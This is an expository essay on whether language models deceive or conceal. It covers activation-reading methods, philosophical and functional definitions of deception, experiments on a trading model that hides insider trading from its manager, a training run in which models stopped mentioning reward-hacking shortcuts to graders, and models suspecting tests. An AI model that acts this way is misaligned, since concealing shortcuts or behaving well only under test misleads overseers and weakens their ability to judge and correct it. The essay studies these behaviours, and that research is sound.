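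On another task, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked one option. The square marked the correct answer 30 times in a row, then a wrong answer on the last question. They tested whether a description of the model's activation could distinguish mistakes caused by the square from mistakes the model would have made anyway. Scores rose early in training but not afterwards, and none of the improvements to the method helped much. The researchers suspect that activations contain little about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

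Longer training made some descriptions better at reproducing activations but less informative about how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing point out that repeating the original text word for word would also score well, since the reconstructor could process it again. Rewarding true claims throughout training reduced false ones mainly by making the descriptions vague. A short period of these rewards at the end of training worked better. It made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but it could not directly train the verbalizer to be right about thoughts that nobody can check.

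### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them, such as "What is the user's occupation?" Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer, for example because they wrote the instructions the other model was reading. Because the auditor can ask a specific question, an oracle is more direct than an autoencoder, which may fill its description with things the auditor does not care about.

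The need for known answers is also its main weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it restricts training to a narrow range of examples and leaves the rest to generalisation. Researchers can label what a text says about the user's job, but they have no comparable labels for whether a model suspects a test or has a hidden motive, so an oracle has to answer those questions by generalising from easier ones. This is the SmartVault problem again, because an oracle could score equally well in training whether it reports what the model represents or what a reader of the text would conclude.

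An oracle also answers only the questions it is given. An auditor who never thinks to ask about the biases of automatic graders may miss the motive even if every answer is true. Like the verbalizer, an oracle can also produce a fluent answer that the activations don't support. Gurnee and colleagues note this risk for methods that describe activations in free text. They regard the lens as a complement to such methods because it requires less compute and is more closely tied to the model's own computation, though it is limited to single tokens.

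### Reportable but unspoken, or unavailable to the model

Content is reportable but unspoken if the model does not mention it but would do so correctly if asked. It is unavailable to the model if the parts that produce its reports have no access to it, so that no question would bring it out. Only reportable content can be something that the model itself withholds. (Whether withholding it is deceptive depends on what deception requires.)

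| What the model leaves out | Does the model use it? | Can the model report it? |
|---|---|---|
| The language of a passage | Yes | Yes |
| The length of a line | Yes, to decide where lines break | Yes, once asked |
| Suspicion in the blackmail test | Probably | Probably, since it often does |
| Unspoken signs of awareness in other tests | Unknown | Unknown |
| An essayist's native language (Qwen3-8B) | Unknown | Poorly, with 32 wordings |
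| How it adds 36 and 59 | Yes, this is the computation itself | It gives a different account |

The ends of the table are fairly secure, but the middle isn't. The 16% and 26% figures count cases where Claude did not mention a suspicion, but they don't show what it would have said if asked. Those cases may include both suspicions Claude could have stated and traces in its activations that it could not report.

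A model's failure to report information does not prove that the information is unavailable to it. The secret-keeping models denied having information that they used all the time, and one of the censored Qwen3 models identified its false answers as false only when it treated them as someone else's. The right question might also have elicited the native languages. Researchers cannot rely on the lens to decide such cases, because it misses concepts that have no single-token name. It also misses information, such as the line length, that enters the J-space only on request.

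A correct report doesn't prove that a model has access to its internal state, either. A model asked whether it had suspected a test could reread the conversation, notice how contrived it was and say yes, as an outsider would. To rule this out, researchers have to change the internal state without changing the text and see whether the report changes too. The experiments with Spanish passages and injected thoughts did this successfully. The blackmail experiment also did this, but removing the words for a suspicion may have affected the report directly.

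For addition, a comparable test would be to switch off one of the two paths, or train the model to use another method, and then ask it again how it got the answer. If the model still described carrying a 1 whatever method it used, its explanation would not depend on its method.

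## What deception requires

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, and anyone who believed that account would be wrong about how the model works. Whether the model deceived them depends on what deception requires. Most philosophers have required an intention to mislead. This requirement excludes insects and perhaps language models, so biologists and AI researchers have proposed definitions that drop intention or replace it with something easier to establish.

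### The traditional account

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The traditional definition of lying is stating to another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it.

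A person can deceive without lying, for example by packing a suitcase so that a thief will think the house is about to be empty. True statements can deceive too. Suppose a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. If the man concludes that she hasn't seen him, she has deceived him. A detector that flagged only statements a model represents as false would miss cases like this.

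A person can also lie without deceiving. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied, but he hasn't deceived them about where the comrade is.

The table applies these terms to someone selling a car with bad brakes.

| What the seller does | Name | Deception on the traditional account? |
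|---|---|---|
| Says the brakes are good, knowing that they are bad | Lying | Yes, if the buyer believes it |
| Truthfully mentions a recent drive over the Alps, so that the buyer will think the brakes are good | Misleading with a true statement | Yes, if the buyer draws that conclusion |
| Says nothing about the brakes | Withholding | Disputed |
| Disconnects the brake warning light | Concealing | Disputed, unless the buyer takes the dark light as a sign of good brakes |
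| Says the brakes are good, believing it | Error | No |

A seller withholds information just by having it and not providing it, but to conceal it, the seller must do something that keeps the buyer from finding out.

Philosophers disagree about whether leaving someone uninformed is deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Feehan argued in 1977 that a person can deceive someone by preventing them from acquiring a true belief or by letting them keep a false one. On this view, a person who hides part of a newspaper so that a friend won't read about a distant earthquake has deceived the friend. Mahon objects that the friend may simply not know about the earthquake, which is different from having a false belief about it.

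The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception includes causing someone to persist in a false belief. If a buyer wrongly thinks a car's brakes are good, the seller deceives the buyer by removing a mechanic's report on the brakes that the buyer would have read. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* similarly counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

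Under either rule, the answer depends on what the other person expects. A buyer who assumes any seller would mention bad brakes will take silence to mean the brakes are good. Users who expect a model to mention its shortcuts may likewise take its silence to mean it used none.

The traditional account would still require the model to intend this result and to know or believe that the users were wrong. Carson loosens the second requirement, so that the deceiver need only not believe the claim is true. In his version, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades a friend that it is deceives the friend if the bridge is dangerous. Even this version doesn't cover the model's explanation of its addition, because nobody has shown that the model intended anything by it.

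### Deception by function

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash in flight, and a receptive female on the ground flashes back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate the reply and eat the males that come down. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that a good definition of deception should include such cases, as biologists do, but exclude mere error.

Biologists often start from misinformation. On a measure developed by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, the information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q is

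I(m, q) = log₂(P(q | m) ÷ P(q))

Suppose a male firefly has a 10% chance of finding a mate in a patch of grass, and a reply flash raises this to 80%. The flash carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits in favour of a mate. If a predator sent it, those 3 bits are misinformation. But a signal sent by mistake could carry the same 3 bits, so misinformation alone can't distinguish deception from error. Skyrms and others therefore also require the signal to systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

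Artiga and Paternotte reject this addition because people tell white lies that help the listener, sometimes at a cost to themselves. They admit that they found no real example of an animal deceiving another to its own disadvantage, and they rely on invented cases to make the point for animals. They also object that camouflage deceives without sending a signal. They define something as deceptive if it has the function of misinforming another party, or of keeping that party from acquiring some information, and it succeeds.

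A function, in this sense, is the effect that explains why a thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the function. The same reasoning explains how a moth can deceive. In an early population, some moths look slightly more like bark than others. Birds overlook these moths more often, so these moths leave more offspring. After many generations, most of the moths look like bark because the wings of earlier moths fooled birds, and this can happen without any moth knowing that birds exist.

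This also separates deception from error. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives an alarm call misinforms its group. But alarm calls exist because they were right often enough to be useful, so the call's function is to inform, and here it failed to do that.

In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, Krstić (2023) applies the idea to people. He uses a theory on which an effect can become a function by helping a trait to reproduce or persist, so learning can create functions within a single lifetime. In one of his examples, women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to enlarge their pupils. Recent studies suggest that large pupils attract men because they are a sign of arousal. The women wanted to look attractive and could not have known that they did so by giving a false impression of arousal. Krstić calls this behaviour deceptive but not deceitful, because its function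 was to mislead but nobody intended to.

Krstić considers the objection that his argument is circular because these examples support the theory only if one already accepts that they involve deception. He replies that rival theories of animal deception classify them in the same way. That won't persuade someone who thinks human deception requires intention, because they have no reason to accept that a theory of animal deception applies to humans. *Deception as Mimicry* answers other objections to the functional account and argues that rival theories put too much emphasis on signals.

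Training also selects, so the functional account can apply to a model without any claim about its intentions. The human simulator in the SmartVault example is a difficult case because it answers with whatever a person watching the camera would believe. If every training label was true, training kept the simulator because it gave true answers, and a false answer about a stolen diamond is an error. But in the version where people mislabelled 10 of 1,000 cases, training favoured the simulator because it gave the same 10 false answers, so misleading people comes close to being its function. One could reply that training rewarded the simulator for matching labels, whether or not anyone believed the false answers. Whether the simulator counts as deceptive therefore depends on how one describes what training selected for.

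### Definitions written for AI

AI researchers often keep intention in their definitions of deception. Drawing on Ward and colleagues (2023) and others, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Applying this definition to a model requires saying what would count as the model attempting something.

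Behavioural definitions try to avoid that problem. Thormann discusses two of them in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a work in progress from 2026. Tarsney (2025) calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Dung (2025) holds that a system can deceive, in a minimal sense, if it causes false beliefs or prevents true ones because doing so serves its goals. He counts a system as having a goal if ascribing that goal helps to explain or predict its behaviour. He also describes such systems along several dimensions, including how skilfully they deceive and how much they know about their situation.

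Thormann objects that these definitions don't reliably separate deception from error. In his example, Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date, and she tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He laughs at her for not knowing it is Monday. She hates being belittled, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday. Mary has made an honest mistake. But she has moved John away from the truth, which meets Tarsney's definition, and his false belief has saved her from further mockery, which Thormann thinks meets Dung's.

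The objection works against Tarsney's definition, which covers any persuasive falsehood regardless of what produced it. Tarsney defines deception this broadly because a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whatever happens inside it. The objection is weaker against Dung's definition. John's agreement protects Mary from mockery, and it would have protected her equally well if his belief had been true, so one can doubt that she acted because a false belief would serve her. Dung also accepts that beliefs matter more than goals when a system has beliefs. Thormann's main target is therefore a system with states that resemble beliefs but may not be beliefs.

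Thormann proposes generalized beliefs and desires, or g-beliefs and g-desires, for these systems. A system g-believes p and g-desires q if it has two states that together function to cause behaviour that would tend to bring about q if p were true. The states must also be separable, so that changing either one while keeping the other can change the behaviour.

A thermostat meets both conditions. If it registers 17°C and its target is 20°C, it turns the heating on. It turns the heating off if the reading rises to 22°C or if someone lowers the target to 15°C. A table lacks this flexibility, and so does an animal that always responds to a predator by making the same call and fleeing in the same way. The conditions are deliberately weaker than the usual ones for belief, such as accuracy and coherence, and they don't require a mind.

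On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if all of the following are true:

- Its behaviour causes the person to believe something false, or prevents the person from coming to believe the truth.
- The system g-believes the truth of the matter.
- The behaviour results from a g-desire that the person be wrong or uninformed, together with a g-belief that the behaviour will achieve this.

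A thermostat can't meet the last condition, because its states concern only temperature. If mistaken forum posts led a model to represent Unicode as having a seahorse emoji, the model doesn't deceive a user by saying that the emoji exists. Hallucinations and fixed reflexes aren't deception either.

The functional account also excludes Mary's mistake and the emoji answer without ascribing beliefs to anyone, so the problem of error doesn't by itself favour Thormann's definition. His better argument is that a system that represents what its listener believes poses a greater risk than one that only repeats a successful trick, because it can adapt its deception to that listener.

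Current models have some of the parts that deception requires. Thormann cites Yang and colleagues (2024), who told models to lie and found that replacing certain late-layer activations with those from honest runs made the answers honest. He also cites Zhu and colleagues, who found that activations encode what characters in a story believe. Neither result shows that a model chose an answer because of its expected effect on a reader's beliefs. To test that, Thormann suggests looking for a representation of the reader acquiring a false belief at the end of a deceptive answer, then altering it to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

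### The coin-flip trader

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical trading system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit or deny it. A quarter of the time, it trades and denies it. Someone who judged only the outcome would call those runs deceitful, but the system doesn't select the denial for its effect on the user. If the coins instead came up "trade" and "deny" 90% of the time each, the system would trade and deny it in 81% of runs, and the denials would be no more intentional.

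Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for output that misrepresents information the system has, with an intent to mislead the recipient and achieve some objective. He describes four mistakes people can make when inferring deceit from output, and he ran experiments on each with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He measured the probability the models gave each possible answer before any software chose one.

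**Deferred commitment** is the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Suppose someone asks a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When asked for the number later, the model says 7. A person who gave that answer would normally have had 7 in mind when they said "DONE". But if the text through "DONE" is the same in every game, the model's internal state at that point is also the same, so it can't explain why the model says 7 in one game and 3 in another. The model could have settled on the same number in every game, but then its answers would cluster on that number.

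In the experiment, the models had to choose secretly from ten numbered options, and their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. So they can keep track of a secret choice if one exists. Luo and colleagues (2026) had reported that models' beliefs about a secret tend to drift over the course of a game. Shkolnikov found similar drift when there was no established choice and almost none when there was.

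**Selection misattribution** is the mistake of assuming that a model's answer is the one it assigned the highest probability. Software usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so it can pick a false answer that the model rated as less likely. Shkolnikov gave Gemma and Qwen a 20-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling software could pick a false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one in five sampled answers in those cases was false. Over all 480 cases, that would be a rate of about 5% for Gemma and 1% for Qwen, so the effect is small on questions like these.

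He also had a random selector choose between the true and false answers, and it chose the false one about 53% of the time. This result illustrates the coin-flip argument but doesn't test it, because a random choice between two answers would be wrong about half the time.

**Utility misattribution** is the mistake of treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributed to it. Here Shkolnikov reconstructed a well-known test by Scheurer and colleagues (2023). A trading system called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it, and its manager, Amy, then asks about the trade. Sometimes the prompt said that Amy already knew about the tip, and sometimes that she did not. The preference for concealment was

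q = P(concealing answer) ÷ (P(concealing answer) + P(truthful answer))

Amy's ignorance raised q by an average of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, but the result depended heavily on the wording.

| Question | Concealing answer | Effect of Amy's ignorance, Gemma | Effect of Amy's ignorance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, such as whether non-public information reached Alpha | No | 59 points | 25 points |
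| Negative, such as whether the merger was unknown to Alpha until its announcement | Yes | 8 points | 1 point |

Part of the effect may be a shift towards the word "No". If Amy's ignorance raises concealment by c points and separately raises the answer "No" by n points, regardless of what "No" means, then for Gemma c + n = 59 and c − n = 8, so c is 33.5 and n is 25.5. For Qwen, c is 13 and n is 12, so almost half of its 25-point effect could be unrelated to concealment. The sentence describing Amy as ignorant began "Amy has no information", which might have contributed to the shift.

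Amy's knowledge probably affects concealment, at least in Gemma, but the reason is unclear. A follow-up experiment on what Amy would come to believe was inconclusive. Shkolnikov also varied whether concealment would preserve or lose the profits, but the models failed checks on whether they had registered this. Even when concealment would lose money, telling Alpha to maximise returns made it more likely, by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen on the positive questions. A model simply pursuing profit would have become less likely to conceal.

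**Emergence misattribution** is the mistake of concluding that a model devised a deceptive strategy that its prompt or training had supplied. One version of the prompt told Alpha to preserve its gains and warned that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. Another version added the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. The tactic raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models reasoned first and Shkolnikov cut off their reasoning before it revealed the answer, the increases were 36 and 29 points.

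Models trained to follow instructions unsurprisingly conceal more when told to. Shkolnikov accepts that the result doesn't rule out models working out such a tactic themselves. He registered the other experiments in advance, but not this one.

Where a strategy comes from matters less for deceit than for agency, which Shkolnikov uses to mean behaviour driven by the system's own objective. His definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system. For example, a salesman who knowingly reads out his employer's false claims deceives his customers, although he didn't write the script.

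### Levels of deception and the missing ground truth

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson devised for animals in 1986. Passive deception is a fixed feature, such as a stick insect's body. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but is a reflex or a learned habit, such as an opossum playing dead. Tactical deception, the only kind they count as strategic, is done for its effect on another's mind, as when a poker player bluffs.

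It is often hard to tell a habit from a tactic. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining even when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. The quirky models, which gave wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared, were probably following a habit.

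The case of a model trained to assess loans is less clear. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned this, or training may have given it a reflex to write more critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle the question.

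To measure how often a deception detector is right, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. These labels are hard to assign because they depend on the model's beliefs and goals. An observer can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or safety, and work out its belief from its action, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are statements, so there may be no other behavior to compare them with.

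Role-play makes deception harder to identify. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may have been writing fiction, in which case its false assurance was no more deceptive than an actor's false line.

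A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie. So researchers can't assume that a model keeps the same belief from one prompt to the next.

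Researchers can label a case as deceptive when the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Those cases are fairly clear, but this method labels every other case as honest, so a detector could score well by recognising only written talk of deception. Training can also remove the written evidence that these labels rely on. In Google's training run, the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention more than tripled.

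Researchers can also train a model to hold a known belief and deny it. Smith and colleagues see promise in the secret-keeping models because the secrets affect what the models do as well as what they say. But researchers still have to verify that training produced a belief and a deliberate denial, and not just a habit of denying. Smith and colleagues argue only that researchers lack the examples to test whether detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors will fail.

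### Four cases under each account

In the first of four cases, a bark-coloured moth rests on a tree, and a bird passes without noticing it. In the second, a thermostat next to a radiator displays 22°C in a room that is mostly at 17°C, and the resident believes the reading. In the third, the coin-flip trader trades on inside information and denies it, and the user believes the denial. In the fourth, Mary persuades John that it is Tuesday.

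| Account | Moth | Thermostat | Coin-flip trader | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No | No | No | No |
| Functional | Yes | No | No, unless its builder meant it to mislead | No |
| Tarsney | Makes no statement | Yes, if a display is a statement | Yes | Yes |
| Dung | Yes, if its camouflage counts as behaviour | No | No | Yes, according to Thormann |
| Thormann (strategic deception) | No | No | No | No |
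| Shkolnikov (deceit) | No | No | No | No |
| Smith and colleagues | Passive, so not strategic | Not strategic | Not strategic | Not strategic |

The accounts disagree most clearly about the moth, both over intention and over whether deception requires a false belief. A bird that sees the moth and takes it for bark has a false belief, while a bird that overlooks the moth is only ignorant of it. On Mahon's distinction, an unnoticed moth would not have deceived the bird even if it had planned its camouflage. For Artiga and Paternotte, keeping the bird uninformed is enough, as long as selection shaped the wings to do so.

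Tarsney wrote his definition for statements by generative AI, so it wasn't meant to cover the moth or Mary, and probably not the thermostat either. The trader is closer to what he had in mind. A coin produced the trader's false report, which makes little difference to users who need protection from such reports but matters a great deal to researchers who want to know whether the system would lie again when it had something to gain.

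Applying each account also requires different evidence. Someone with only a transcript and the facts can often apply Tarsney's definition. Applying the functional account requires knowing why evolution, training or a designer produced the behaviour. To apply Thormann's account, researchers would need to identify states inside the model and show that they caused the answer, which no one has yet done for a model that misled a user.

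## Whether unexamined structure counts as concealment

Nobody has shown that a model left something out of an answer because it intended to mislead someone. The functional account of deception doesn't require intent, because a function depends on what selection favoured. People who think models conceal things can therefore argue from how models were trained, without claiming that a model wants anything.

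### The argument for concealment

The argument has four premises:

1. The model encodes information that would change an overseer's judgement.
2. Its outputs leave the overseer with a false belief.
3. The model omits the information because training favoured the omission.
4. A signal whose function is to mislead is deceptive, even if nobody intends it to mislead.

An overseer is anyone responsible for judging the model, such as a safety tester or a hospital that uses it. If all four premises hold for some piece of information, the model deceives the overseer about it. Premises 1 and 3 would be enough for concealment, because a person can fail to find something out without believing anything false.

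The argument has a gap, though, because training can favour an omission for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" without mentioning Texas, presumably because people usually finish such sentences that way. An omission has the function of misleading only if training favoured it because it kept somebody uninformed. The argument works only if premise 3 means this, and most of the disputed cases depend on whether training favoured the omission for that reason.

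### Information that would change a judgement

The best support for premise 1 is a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. If a model does nothing destructive in 100 test runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of destructive behaviour is below about 3%, since a higher rate would produce 100 clean runs less than 5% of the time. If the tester learns that the model suspected a test in 26 of those runs and discards them, the limit rises only to about 4%. But if the model suspected a test in all 100 runs and behaved well only for that reason, the tester could not use the result to predict its behaviour in real use.

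The main objection is that "encodes" covers too much. The networks that predict race from chest X-rays get the information from the X-rays, so the X-rays encode race too, and nobody would call that concealment. An overseer has more reason to care if a network uses race in a diagnosis, but the researchers did not run the intervention that would test whether these networks do.

Premise 1 is also impossible to establish for content that nobody has examined. An overseer can reasonably worry about what such content might be, but that worry isn't evidence that the content would change a judgement. The premise is therefore well supported only for a few pieces of information that researchers have already found.

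### False beliefs

Premise 2 is easiest to defend when a model states something false, as the censored Qwen3 models do about Xinjiang. A model can also mislead by leaving something out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which models were given a hint about the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint often changed a model's answer, but the model's written reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. A reader who assumed the reasoning was complete would wrongly conclude that the hint had made no difference.

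Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, object that nobody knows how often a model with nothing to hide would mention what influenced its answer. Researchers disagree about how closely written reasoning matches the computation behind an answer, so some influences would probably go unmentioned even by such a model. A reader who knows this won't conclude anything from an omission. Premise 2 can therefore be true of one overseer and false of another. For example, the model's account of how it added 36 and 59 might mislead a pupil, but not a researcher who has read the study that refuted it.

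Summerfield and colleagues also criticise a study of "spontaneous deception". Its researchers told a model that it was an assistant at an electric-vehicle company and had it write positive comments about the company's research. They then told it that the company was under audit and asked it to report any unethical requests. The model did not mention the comments. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the researchers confused an omission with an act, but this objection is weak because the auditors had asked a direct question. Their better objection is that the model may not have regarded the request for positive comments as unethical, in which case it had nothing to report.

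### What training favoured

To find out whether an omission was favoured because it misled, one can compare two graders, one who already knows the omitted information and one who doesn't:

advantage due to ignorance = (advantage of omitting it with the uninformed grader) − (advantage of omitting it with the informed grader)

If graders simply prefer short answers, leaving something out earns the same bonus whether or not the grader already knows about it, so the difference is zero. But under Google's accidental penalty for shortcuts, a grader that sees only the written reasoning deducts c points if the model mentions a shortcut and nothing if it doesn't. A grader that had already found the shortcut in the code would deduct c points either way. The model therefore gains c points by staying silent only when the grader doesn't know about the shortcut.

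This is the best support for premise 3. But the silence kept information from a scoring process, and it misled any people who later read the reasoning only as a side effect. Similarly, a bark-coloured moth escapes a passing hiker's notice, although its colouring evolved only to hide it from birds. On a strict reading of the functional account, the silence had the function of misinforming the scoring process but not of misinforming people.

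Another objection is that training can select for omission only if some outputs disclose the information and others leave it out. At the start of Google's run, the model mentioned about 89% of its shortcuts, so training could reward the cases where it didn't. An image classifier outputs only a number, so training never compared a version that disclosed its cue with one that didn't, and could not have favoured omission. Most of what a model leaves out is probably like the classifier's cue, since models rarely produce descriptions of their own computation that training could reward or penalise.

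### Function without intention

The case for premise 4 is that an overseer with a false belief is in much the same position whether or not anyone intended it. If training has favoured outputs that graders fail to see through, more training with the same graders will make the problem worse. "Error" is a poor word for this, because errors don't usually become more common as a result of fooling people.

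Summerfield and colleagues set a stricter standard: an agent deceives only if it misleads another agent with false information while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth. This rules out the moth, but a model could meet the standard without proof that it intended to deceive. The secret-keeping models come close, because they used a fact such as the user's gender while denying that they had it, but they may not have retrieved the fact when they denied having it.

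Someone who rejects premise 4 can accept the rest of the argument and call the result selected misinformation. The facts would be the same, but the word chosen affects what people expect. If an overseer blocks one way of misleading, a system that represents the overseer's beliefs might find another, while a habit selected by training will usually just fail, like a dark moth's camouflage on a white wall. People who hear "deceptive" tend to expect the system that adapts, but premise 4 doesn't justify that expectation.

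### A warning from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers. Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

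Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar faults. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and attributes beliefs and desires to models without establishing that they have them. One of their examples is a study of evaluation awareness, in which researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each one came from a test. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a network trained to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

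They also suggest changing the story to see how much of the alarm comes from it. A model told to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down may waver between the two. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better may waver in the same way, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

Some later evidence addresses part of this criticism. In the blackmail experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's activations and saw its behaviour change, which is better evidence than a transcript. But they did not try removing unrelated directions, a control that Summerfield and colleagues would presumably have wanted.

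The warning weakens the argument from training less, since that argument ascribes no beliefs or desires to the model. It still applies to how researchers support the argument, because a claim about function also needs a comparison. Google's comparison was the run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models could scheme in theory, and they don't claim that none do. They want more rigorous experiments because they take the risks seriously.

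### The case for an ordinary limit

People who think that unexamined structure is just a limit on human understanding can make four points of their own:

- Opacity is a relation between a process and a person with limited time and concepts.
- Nobody acquires a false belief where nobody asked a question.
- The weights and activations lie open to anyone with access.
- Human brains are unexamined in the same way.

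The point about relations comes from philosophical work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its elements that are relevant to knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Greif (2022), in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that people differ in what they know about a process and in what they need to know. A patient may care only whether a diagnosis depended on race, while an engineer may need to know which layer to repair.

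Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition gives a reason not to treat opacity as concealment. The model uses two paths to add, which were presumably opaque to everybody until Lindsey and colleagues traced them. Tracing them did not change the model's weights. If opacity were a form of concealment, the model would have stopped concealing its method once the paths were traced, without any change in what it did.

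But concealment, like opacity, depends on what an observer knows. A key under a doormat stops being hidden when a burglar finds it, even though nobody has moved it. The two differ in how the ignorance came about. Somebody put the key under the mat to keep other people from finding it, whereas the addition paths weren't arranged to keep anyone from finding them.

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) identifies three causes of opacity: secrecy by companies and governments, people's lack of technical training, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Unexplained neurons mostly belong in the third group. Google's unmentioned shortcuts don't fit any of the three very well. Nobody was keeping them secret, and a programmer could understand a typical one once somebody pointed it out. They went unmentioned because training had rewarded not mentioning them, so scale and complexity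 can't account for everything a model leaves out.

### Questions that nobody asked

An overseer who has never thought about a particular neuron has no false belief about it. This is a good reason not to call the whole unexamined part of a model deceptive, because nobody has ever had a belief about most of it.

The reply that no one asked is weaker when the question is implicit. Someone who tests whether a model deletes important files wants to know what it would do with real files, and treats its behaviour as the answer. If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the tester will come to believe something false, even though they never put the question into words.

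An overseer could also mistakenly hold a general belief, such as that the model contains nothing dangerous. Premise 2 would then require the model's outputs to have caused or sustained that belief, as months of harmless answers might. But if the belief came from the developer's press release, any deception was the developer's.

### Access and understanding

Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* says that the information needed to understand a model "isn't hidden", because researchers can see all its weights, activations and attention patterns. This is true of Goodfire's own work and of models with public weights, but users of a commercial service usually can't see any of this information.

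A person with full access to a system may still not be able to understand what is in it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature in it. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, includes a similar observation that being free to inspect a system makes little practical difference when the system is complicated enough.

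Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, explains how a system can be open and still not be understood. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system follows.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved.

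Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A person with an image and the weights of a small network could trace every neuron's response to the image and predict how the network would classify it. They might still not know why the network classifies images correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Creel argues that people can know how the learning algorithm works without knowing the algorithm that the network learned.

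For large models, no person could even trace the calculation. The 70-billion-weight Llama model performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one per second, a person would need over 4,400 years to follow them. The philosopher Søgaard argues in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that size alone is enough to make a model's predictions opaque. His example is a simple statistical model in which each number has an obvious meaning, such as how often a word appears in positive reviews. With a billion such numbers, nobody could hold in mind the ones that produced a given prediction.

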